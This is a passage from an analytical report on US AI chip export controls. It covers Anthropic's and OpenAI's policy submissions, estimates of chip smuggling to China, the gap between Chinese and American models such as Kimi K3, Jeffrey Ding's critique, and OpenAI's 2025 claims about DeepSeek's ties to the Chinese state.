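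The rule would also have cost Anthropic much less than it would have cost cloud companies, which stood to lose foreign business. Oracle, for example, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and according to CSIS this would probably have taken the company over the 7% limit for a single Tier 2 country. Anthropic sells access to its models and can serve many foreign customers from data centres in the US. The rule's restrictions on model weights would have applied to Anthropic, but a company that keeps its weights secret already has reason to store them in few places.

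### OpenAI's version of the same rule

Six weeks before Anthropic's comment, OpenAI (2025) asked the White House to keep the three tiers but change which countries belonged in them. Any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and had a fairly low risk of diverting chips could join Tier 1. Tier 2 would shrink to countries with a record of letting controlled chips reach China or its allies, though buyers there could still get advanced chips if their security was good enough. OpenAI also wanted to abolish country caps on compute for Tier 1. The existing Tier 1 already had none, so this would have mattered mainly to the many countries that moved up.

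OpenAI described this as applying a "commercial growth lens" to export policy, and borrowed two terms from sales planning. The total addressable market is everyone who could buy a product, which OpenAI took to be the whole world except China and its few allies. The serviceable addressable market is the part a seller can realistically reach, which here meant the countries that would prefer to build on American AI. The government's job would be to win over as many of these countries as possible.

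| | Diffusion rule | Anthropic's request | OpenAI's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | No cap | No change | A much larger group, with no caps |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 H100s each for 2025–2027 | More chips in return for anti-smuggling agreements | Many join the top tier; secure buyers elsewhere can get chips |
| Small orders without a licence | Just under 1,700 H100s | A lower limit | No specific request |
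| China | No advanced chips | Keep the new control on the H20 as well | Possibly extend controls to chips for running models at scale |
| Weights of closed models | Licence for the most advanced | Restrictions on some models | Controls, "if any", that also promote American models |

Anthropic and OpenAI more or less agreed on China. OpenAI did not name the H20, but a control on chips for running models at scale would have covered it. The companies disagreed about third countries. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with other governments. Anthropic put most weight on control, and OpenAI on promotion.

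OpenAI's version would have suited a company seeking customers and data centres around the world. OpenAI had more than 400 million users worldwide, and chips in more countries would have let it serve them from more places. It openly wrote that policy in Tier 1 should aim to expand the market share of American AI as far as possible. Anthropic's version would have kept more of the scarce supply of chips in the United States.

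The weak point in OpenAI's plan is the test for joining Tier 1. A government can sincerely promise to use AI democratically, and its customs officers can still miss a container of smuggled chips. Preventing smuggling would therefore depend mostly on the security requirements, and as more countries joined, BIS would have to monitor more places with the same staff. Anthropic's plan was safer against smuggling but did more damage to countries that had done nothing wrong.

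### Would the rule have pushed other countries towards China?

That damage was the main objection to the diffusion rule. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* makes the case in its title, and The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) warned that dividing the world into two classes might achieve the opposite of what the US intended. CSIS argued that Tier 2 governments would resent a rule designed to keep them a generation behind, and that some would work together on technology that was less advanced but did not depend on Washington. Chinese open-weights models would be the natural starting point, and anyone could move them across borders without a licence because the rule exempted open weights.

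Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, the third largest in the world, and the diffusion rule would have hurt Malaysia more than any other country. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity. A cap on Malaysia's chip imports would have closed a route for Chinese companies to use advanced chips, but it would also have restricted everyone else who wanted to build data centres there.

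Anthropic's first answer was that Tier 2 countries had no other supplier. Huawei could barely supply China, and Amodei noted in January 2025 that no significant cluster of its AI chips existed outside the country. Anyone who wanted a large number of the best chips would have to accept American terms. The proposed agreements would make those terms easier to accept, since a country could qualify for a larger allocation.

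In 2026 Anthropic reversed the objection with its pessimistic scenario for 2028, in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. They run on older Chinese chips, which China can spare because its own developers use American chips bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad. On this account, selling chips to China would free Huawei to compete in the rest of the world.

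This argument is convincing for chips in the short term, and even CSIS agreed that Huawei could not soon replace Nvidia. It is much less convincing for models, because a country can adopt Chinese AI without Huawei by downloading Qwen or DeepSeek and running it on the Nvidia chips it already has. A cap may even encourage this, since a country with few chips has little hope of training its own model and good reason to use a free one.

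Anthropic's position has also changed. In 2025 it treated the spread of data centres overseas as a danger in itself. By May 2026 it was urging the government to promote American AI hardware and models abroad to deny China a foothold. OpenAI had proposed a similar approach in March 2025.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips avoids much of this trouble because it mainly targets data centres with large Chinese customers instead of rationing chips by country. This addresses the danger more precisely than capping exports to most of the world, as long as exporters know who will use the chips and admit it.

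The government has been less receptive to Anthropic's request on small orders. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* described a possible replacement for the diffusion rule, with a simplified process for orders of up to 1,000 GB300s. By CSIS's conversion, that is about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the no-licence limit that Anthropic had wanted to lower, though a simplified process is still stricter than requiring no licence.

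### Chip sales to China since 2025

After Anthropic sent its comment, the Trump administration loosened the limits on sales to China itself, first for the H20 and then for the stronger H200. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

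Those chips would have made a considerable difference if they had all arrived. Amodei had argued that the controls were meant to stop millions of chips from getting through, not a few tens of thousands, and six months of approvals came close to the first million. But the records list the chips as approved, not shipped. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had permission, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

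By late 2026 few American chips were reaching China legally, as Anthropic wanted, but no firm rule required this, and either Nvidia or BIS could change its mind. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

By May 2026, Anthropic's requests had shifted towards enforcement, and it no longer asked for country caps. It wanted action on smuggling and overseas data centres, and tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories still use older deep ultraviolet lithography machines and rely on foreign companies to maintain them. Cutting off parts and repairs would slow Huawei's chip production, so controls would limit China's domestic supply as well as its imports. The effect on Anthropic's business would be much the same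 as that of a chip control, since Chinese developers would have less compute.

Congress has been moving in the same direction. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that lawmakers began adding three export control measures to the annual defence bill in July 2026. The three measures, which Beijing denounced, are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The Chip Security Act, which dates from 2025, is meant to make smuggling harder by having chipmakers verify where their chips are. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt the same limits on chipmaking equipment as the US. In August two senators, one from each party, introduced four more bills to tighten export controls and track China's AI capabilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

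Of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales the most. It would bar exports to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, endorsed them on 3 December 2026. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the final bill, but Congress had not yet voted on it.

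The proposed ban is milder than what Anthropic has asked for. It would cover Blackwell chips, but BIS could keep licensing the previous-generation H200 case by case. Amodei wanted to ban even the H20, which is much weaker than either. If the ban ran for eighteen months from the start of 2027, it would end in mid-2028, in the middle of the period when Anthropic thinks a lead matters most.

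## Whether chip controls do what their advocates say

Chip controls work only if they leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have had, and if that makes their models worse or later. There is good evidence that these developers are short of compute, but the effect on their models is harder to judge, mostly because they have been using American chips anyway.

### How much less compute China has

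In April 2025 Anthropic cited an Epoch AI finding that American developers had been increasing their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates the American advantage grows by two-thirds every year and is 4.6 times as large after three years. Anthropic took the difference as a sign that export controls had slowed Chinese developers.

The dates fit that explanation poorly. Chinese growth slowed in late 2021, but the US did not restrict the A100 and H100 until October 2022, and Chinese developers could buy the H800, a slightly weaker version of the H100, for another year. Epoch AI was also more confident in some of its figures for individual models than in others, and called one speculative. In November 2026 Epoch AI still put growth in training compute for the leading language models at fivefold a year, but gave no separate figure for China.

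The forecast that Huawei would make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 has a firmer basis. It comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire multiplied the speed of each chip on the two companies' roadmaps by the number each company might make. Because Huawei's real output is uncertain, heworked through two cases. The high case assumes Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, which gives the 4% figure. The middle case assumes one million, which gives about 2%. Anthropic quoted the figure that was more generous to Huawei.

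Newer estimates are similar. In September 2026 Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would then have just under 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, or 6% under Epoch AI's most favourable assumptions for Huawei. In Senate testimony that June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate of 1–2%, which compares Huawei with the whole United States instead of Nvidia alone.

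High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip output. Huawei has been using foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

Anthropic attributes the elevenfold American advantage to "one study" and does not explain the method. Other estimates vary widely, depending on what they count. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counted only chips made in 2026. It put the American advantage at 21 to 49 times if China got no American chips, and at 1.2 to 6.7 times if Nvidia could sell H200s to China freely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. It put 72% of the computing power in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

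That is an advantage of about seven to one, so eleven to one is plausible under tighter controls. But such figures count a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia as Malaysian, so they overstate China's shortage.

The controls didn't cause all of the American advantage in chips, either. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they would have bought fewer chips in any case. McGuire notes that Nvidia got 20–25% of its revenue from China before the controls. That included gaming chips, but if China had kept a similar share of AI chips, the American advantage would now be closer to three to one.

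### How far behind Chinese models are

Testers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months, from when an American model reaches a certain score to when a Chinese model matches it. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. Most later estimates compare open-weights models with closed ones, which is a reasonable substitute because the strongest open-weights models are Chinese. Epoch AI has published two such comparisons, one of general ability and one, in its *Data Insights*, of cyber skills. The Decoder reports a third, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

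| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models (CAISI) | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Open and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open models and the frontier (AISI, in The Decoder) | 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
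| Open and closed models, cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

A gap in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. The four-month gap in the table equaled 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best models have gained an average of 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. Progress has apparently sped up, so each month of delay now leaves a developer further behind in ability than it used to. Public comparisons also leave out models that American developers have not released publicly, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026.

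When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the gap between US and Chinese models seemed almost to disappear. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app) in tests by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's general text ranking, it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40% less. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

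K3 did less well on broader tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares K3 with its rivals on 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Those are good results, though Moonshot chose the benchmarks.

British and American government testers then measured skill at cyberattacks, which matters most to the security argument. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 performed significantly below the newest American models at tasks such as writing code to exploit software flaws. K3 was very close to American models at ordinary commercial work but well behind at cyberattacks, so it is a more serious threat to American developers' sales than to American computer networks.

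### The chips behind Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and training a model that size takes many chips. Information about the chips used to train K3 comes mostly from officials and unnamed sources.

A week after the release, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking export rules. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models." The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which American companies may not sell to Chinese ones.

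Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, and would need more for its next model. The Next Web describes a separate arrangement through Alibaba for 20,000 chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company could access Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not specify whether it rented or bought them. Buying them would have broken US rules, while renting them abroad was generally legal at the time.

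In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report on a contract for 32 servers with B300s, another Blackwell chip. Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server held the usual eight chips, the contract covered 256, far too few to train K3. The same month, researchers found technical traces of Blackwells in Chinese models, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026).

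Moonshot very probably trained K3 on American chips, then, but nobody has shown publicly how many of them it obtained illegally.

### Did the controls fail, or did Chinese developers evade them?

A critic can point out that nearly four years after the controls began, a Chinese start-up came within weeks of the best American models on some tests. Anthropic answers that Chinese developers stay close by smuggling chips, renting them overseas and copying American models through distillation, so the government should close those routes. Both accounts predict a small gap, so we can't tell from the gap which is right.

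Anthropic's account is also hard to disprove, because Anthropic can take a large gap between American and Chinese models as a sign that the controls are working and a small one as a sign that they need to be tighter. A Chinese developer that reached the frontier using only Chinese chips would be evidence against the controls. Moonshot's K3 is not such a case, and the company's efforts to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips suggest it thinks compute matters.

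It helps to ask how large a gap the known shortage should produce. The compute used for leading models grows fivefold a year, and Amodei guessed that better techniques cut the cost of a given result fourfold a year. Together that is a twentyfold improvement. A developer with the same techniques and a seventh of the compute would be behind by

t = log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65 years, or about 8 months.

This is close to what CAISI measured. AI advances so fast that even a severe chip shortage sets a country back only months, so an eight-month gap doesn't show that the controls do nothing. If the American advantage would have been three to one without the controls, the gap would have been a little over four months. On these figures, the controls have gained the US three or four months. The estimate is crude because it assumes that both sides put the same share of their chips into their best models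 and that neither copies the other.

Anthropic's hopes for tighter controls also look optimistic under this formula. An elevenfold advantage gives a lead of just under 10 months. The earlier calculation gave 12 months because it assumed that Chinese developers' compute would grow only threefold a year. With equal growth, the US would need 20 times as much compute as China for a 12-month lead and 400 times as much for a 24-month lead.

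### Lobsters, baby bumps and servers

How much the controls could still achieve depends partly on how many chips are smuggled into China. In its April 2025 comment, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, alongside live lobsters. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025) reports that an Nvidia spokesperson responded by telling American firms to innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics," and added that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Anthropic stood by its comment.

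Nvidia was right to dispute Anthropic's example of chips smuggled in a fake baby bump. Anthropic's footnote leads to a 2022 story about a woman carrying more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are ordinary PC parts. Another Anthropic example, a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China through South Korea, is just as weak. Those chips were worth about $226 each, a hundredth of the price of an H100, and the shipments began two years before the US restricted AI chips.

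But these examples were a poor guide to the scale of smuggling. Servers full of AI chips are indeed too big to hide under clothing, and smugglers have generally shipped them as freight, using shell companies and false paperwork. Anthropic gave a better example in the same comment, an alleged $390 million fraud in Singapore involving servers with Nvidia chips.

Larger cases followed. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the prosecutors said explicitly that $510 million worth had reached China in the spring of 2025, and other passages of the indictment suggest that they believed at least half of the $2.5 billion worth had gone there. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips,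 while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

Epoch AI used them to estimate the total in two ways:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Public allegations covered the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this for false reports and chips that never arrived, then raised it on the assumption that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The result was about 530,000.
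- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely number of chips each one sold, and got about 700,000.

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 660,000 H100s through the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the allegedly smuggled chips, and because Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had earlier estimated 452,000, but both estimates build on the same work by the Center for a New American Security, so they don't independently confirm each other.

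Trade figures may also be evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large, and servers are a product that smugglers want.

Nvidia kept rejecting such reports. It told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters", which smugglers supposedly built to pass inspection, then took apart and shipped to China. After Kratsios accused Moonshot in July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

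Huang later changed position, testifying at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Newsweek reported that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. Proof of smuggling strengthens the case for rules that would limit Nvidia's sales, so Huang's admission went against the company's commercial interest and is more convincing than the earlier denials.

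Chip controls still raise a rival's costs when buyers evade them through smuggling. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the normal price.

### Do controls help China in the long run?

Huang has long argued that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. He said that the controls "gave them the spirit" and that government support sped up their work (*Financial Times*, quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Sales figures lend this some support. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero.

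Huawei's revenue shows that it has customers, but not that it can make good chips in large numbers, and the evidence on that point favours the controls. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The limits on chipmaking machines are a large part of the reason. The Chinese government also wants independence from American chips whatever Washington does. After the US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip.

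Huang's argument gets stronger after 2030. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits that year, which could partly make up for its older machines, and a protected home market will help pay for the work. So the controls may well delay China now but leave it with a stronger chip industry later.

Scarcity may also make Chinese developers more efficient. In testimony to the House in April 2026, Chan said limited compute and capital were one reason Chinese companies focus on efficient models and on getting AI into wide use. Anthropic replies that finding better techniques takes experiments, which also need compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much compute as American ones to get the same results. If he was right, scarcity had not yet made them more efficient overall than American developers.

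K3 also counts against the idea that a shortage of chips helps Chinese developers by forcing them to be efficient. Moonshot caught up by using Nvidia's best chips to build the largest open-weights model in the world. Still, low running costs are a large part of Chinese models' appeal to customers, and the controls may have encouraged developers to reduce those costs.

### Jeffrey Ding's critique

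Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, published the most thorough critique of Anthropic's reasoning, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in ChinAI about two weeks after the *2028* paper. Ding identifies seven assumptions that Anthropic treats as settled. The most important are that powerful AI will arrive within about two years, that armies and economies will absorb it almost at once, and that China would be better than the US at absorbing it.

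Ding observes that Amodei's forecast had moved from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, and that people in the field have been saying "two years away" since at least 2017. Ding's research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and supply. Chinese companies use cloud computing at half the American rate, which counts against China's supposed advantage.

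If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s would matter more than a lead of a few months in 2028. Supporters of the controls accept much of this reasoning. In an article cited by Brookings, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote that many decisions about chip exports depend on how soon one expects superintelligence.

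Ding's weaker argument is about timing. A forecast that slips by a year may still be roughly right, and a reader commented under the article that Ding had given only a sentence to the possibility of AI speeding up its own development. Slow adoption is a better objection, but it applies to some uses of AI more than others. An army has to reorganise to use AI in its logistics, while a hacking unit can use a better model the day it gets one. Anthropic's best evidence of danger concerns hacking.

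"Dogma" is too strong a word for a paper that answers the objections about Chinese chipmaking and efficiency. But Ding is right that Anthropic describes only two futures and never says what would change its mind. Ding also points out that tighter chip controls make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety, especially if future agreements rely on checks built into the chips. Anthropic says it wants this cooperation but doesn't mention that drawback.

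### How well the remedy fits the danger

Chip controls address some of the dangers Anthropic describes much better than others. They work best against uses that need a lot of compute, such as running millions of copies of a model for an army or a surveillance service, because a country can have an excellent model but too few chips to use it widely. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected China to match American models that year, which was too early, but argued that the US would keep its advantage in total compute.

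The controls are less effective against a danger that comes from a single model. One developer can gather enough chips to train it even when the country as a whole is short of them, as Moonshot did. If the developer then publishes the weights, criminals anywhere can use them. The controls delay this by only a few months, but the delay is useful because American companies can spend it finding and repairing flaws in their software with better models than the attackers have.

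Chip controls do almost nothing against repression that already exists. Anthropic cites facial recognition in Xinjiang, but the police there already have systems that work without the newest models or chips.

Better enforcement targets the danger more precisely than wider controls would, because it takes chips only from buyers barred from having them, but its effect would be modest. If a third of China's compute is smuggled and customs records include it, ending the trade would raise the American advantage in compute from seven to one to about ten to one and add one to two months to the American lead.

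Rented chips may matter more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explained in May that BIS could restrict data centres abroad by attaching conditions to chip exports, and suspected that BIS had deliberately left renting unrestricted. BIS did restrict it in November. But BIS has little power over data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to an American company is not an export, even if a foreign company owns the buyer. The government would probably need a new law to stop Chinese developers from renting chips there.

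## OpenAI's 2025 submission calling DeepSeek state-controlled

Chip controls can't restrict a model that a Chinese developer has already trained and published. OpenAI addressed this problem on 13 March 2025, seven weeks after DeepSeek released R1, in a 15-page submission to the White House office that was drafting the administration's AI strategy. OpenAI wrote that R1 was no better than several American models, but that it showed the American lead was narrowing. OpenAI's wording was narrower and vaguer than the call to ban DeepSeek that technology sites reported.

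### What OpenAI claimed

One paragraph on the third page contains five claims about DeepSeek:

1. The Chinese state subsidises DeepSeek.
2. The Chinese state controls it.
3. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, so it is risky to build on them in critical infrastructure.
4. Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and DeepSeek uses the data to train better systems for the party.
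5. DeepSeek's models are readier than others to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud.

OpenAI gave evidence only for the claim about crime, linking to a test by the network equipment maker Cisco. The other claims could still be true, but OpenAI named no Chinese law, subsidy, shareholder or official to support them.

OpenAI mentioned DeepSeek again in the chapter on copyright, where it argued that American developers must be free to train on copyrighted work because Chinese developers will do so anyway. That request is unrelated to whether DeepSeek's models are safe to use.

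### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's submission raises a ban on models only in its chapter on export controls, which never mentions DeepSeek. In that chapter, OpenAI proposed keeping the diffusion rule's tiers of countries and listed security requirements that "could" apply to data centres in the most favoured tier. One was a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and on "models that violate user privacy and create security risks." TechRadar's headline, however, said that OpenAI was calling on the US government to ban DeepSeek.

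That phrase could cover every Chinese model, on the assumption that they all violate privacy. It could also cover only the Chinese models that do violate it, or any model that does, wherever it was made. The wording best fits a ban on some Chinese models, but OpenAI proposed no test for deciding which. It presumably had DeepSeek in mind, since it had written five pages earlier that DeepSeek's users give up "their privacy and security."

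The requirement would have applied to data centres in friendly countries that wanted American technology. It would not obviously have stopped an American from using DeepSeek's app, or an American company from running DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. After the first reports, OpenAI told Wiggers of TechCrunch that it did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek, but wanted more countries to get American chips if their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology.

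TechRadar also wrote that OpenAI wanted to ban DeepSeek from governments, armed forces and intelligence services. The submission doesn't propose this. Its closest requirement is that data centres have no dealings with Chinese military and intelligence services, which concerns a data centre's customers, not the models it runs.

OpenAI was firmer about hardware. It wrote that American policy "should" coordinate global bans on "CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips." It listed these bans among ways to expand American companies' market share, so it openly presented them as commercial policy.

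Two other requests would have affected Chinese models without banning them. OpenAI suggested that the government test foreign models for back doors and "malign influence," and it proposed a faster process for approving AI tools for government use. The approval criteria could include being incorporated in the US and passing a foreign ownership check, which would be very hard for a Chinese developer.

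The headlines therefore overstated the request. But OpenAI had described DeepSeek in almost the same words as the models it wanted to exclude, so reporters understandably combined the two passages.

### What the claims mean for each way of using DeepSeek

OpenAI did not distinguish DeepSeek's hosted service from its downloadable weights, and some of its claims apply to only one of them.

| Claim | Hosted service in China | Weights on the user's own machines |
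|---|---|---|
| China can demand user data | Applies to everything users type | Doesn't apply, unless other software sends data out |
| DeepSeek trains on user data | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| China can order DeepSeek to alter a model | Possible at any time, even for selected users | Possible only before a version is published |
| The model helps with crime | Applies, though the provider can add filters or block accounts | Applies, and nobody can block a user |

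State subsidy and control threaten security only if they contribute to these other dangers. A subsidy makes a model cheaper, which is not a security problem in itself. In the same submission, OpenAI asked for tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for American data centres.

### What Chinese law allows

Chinese law largely supports the claim about user data, though OpenAI cited none of it. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies want data for a criminal or national security investigation. Companies have no independent court in which to challenge demands they consider excessive.

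DeepSeek's hosted service collects a lot of data that the Chinese authorities could request. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government lists as a Chinese military company. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this company is China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and that the app contained tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent.

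China's foreign ministry had replied to such worries in February 2025, saying that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. This does not address the main worry, since the demands that OpenAI described would be legal in China.

American providers must also hand over data when a US court orders it, even if they store it abroad. A German company might not want either government reading its files. The difference is that an American provider can contest an order in court and sometimes wins.

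The second half of the claim, that DeepSeek trains systems on user data "for the CCP's use," is much weaker. Many developers train on users' conversations, and OpenAI itself trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out. OpenAI offered no evidence that DeepSeek was building anything specifically for the party.

The law is less clear on whether the state could make DeepSeek sabotage a model. No statute explicitly requires a company to do this, and Huawei, which OpenAI gave as the precedent, once commissioned legal opinions that Chinese law gave the state no power to demand back doors in its equipment. But a duty to "support" intelligence work is vague enough to cover a great deal, and few Chinese companies would risk refusing. OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek "could be compelled" is therefore reasonable, though no public evidence shows that the state has compelled DeepSeek to sabotage a model.

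The state already shapes Chinese models' answers about politics. Rules from 2023 require AI services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values." Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that US government testers at CAISI got four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers from DeepSeek's models as from American models on a set of politically sensitive questions. CAISI ran the downloaded weights, so the bias doesn't depend on using the service in China.

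### Who owns and pays for DeepSeek

In March 2025 the public evidence did not show that the Chinese state controlled DeepSeek, and TechRadar noted that there was no direct evidence of it. The company belonged to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. The state had not favoured High-Flyer either. According to Lawfare, Beijing's 2021 crackdown on speculative investment forced the fund to change direction.

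Most of the evidence of state ties concerned DeepSeek's location and affiliations. According to CyberScoop, the April 2025 House report noted that the company is part of the Hangzhou Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor, a state-sponsored development zone, and has links to Zhejiang Lab. Being part of such a zone doesn't put officials in charge of the company, though it may well bring subsidies.

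State support for AI in China is large but uneven. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than 10 a year before 2018, according to PitchBook data in Fortune (2026). MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* found that chipmaking gets the heaviest support. The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee says state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. That finding covers the industry as a whole, and DeepSeek's own funding had changed by the time the report came out.

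DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, more than a year after OpenAI called it state-subsidised. It raised over $7 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). The other main backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, also concluded that the deal secured Liang's hold on the company.

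The state's share of the funding grew in a second round that October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* found that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. These institutions supplied about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in June, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's figures. That is roughly $4.3 billion. Among the investors were the national AI fund, the insurer China Life, and China Mobile, whose infrastructure had worried the House committee. Company registration records also list both China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

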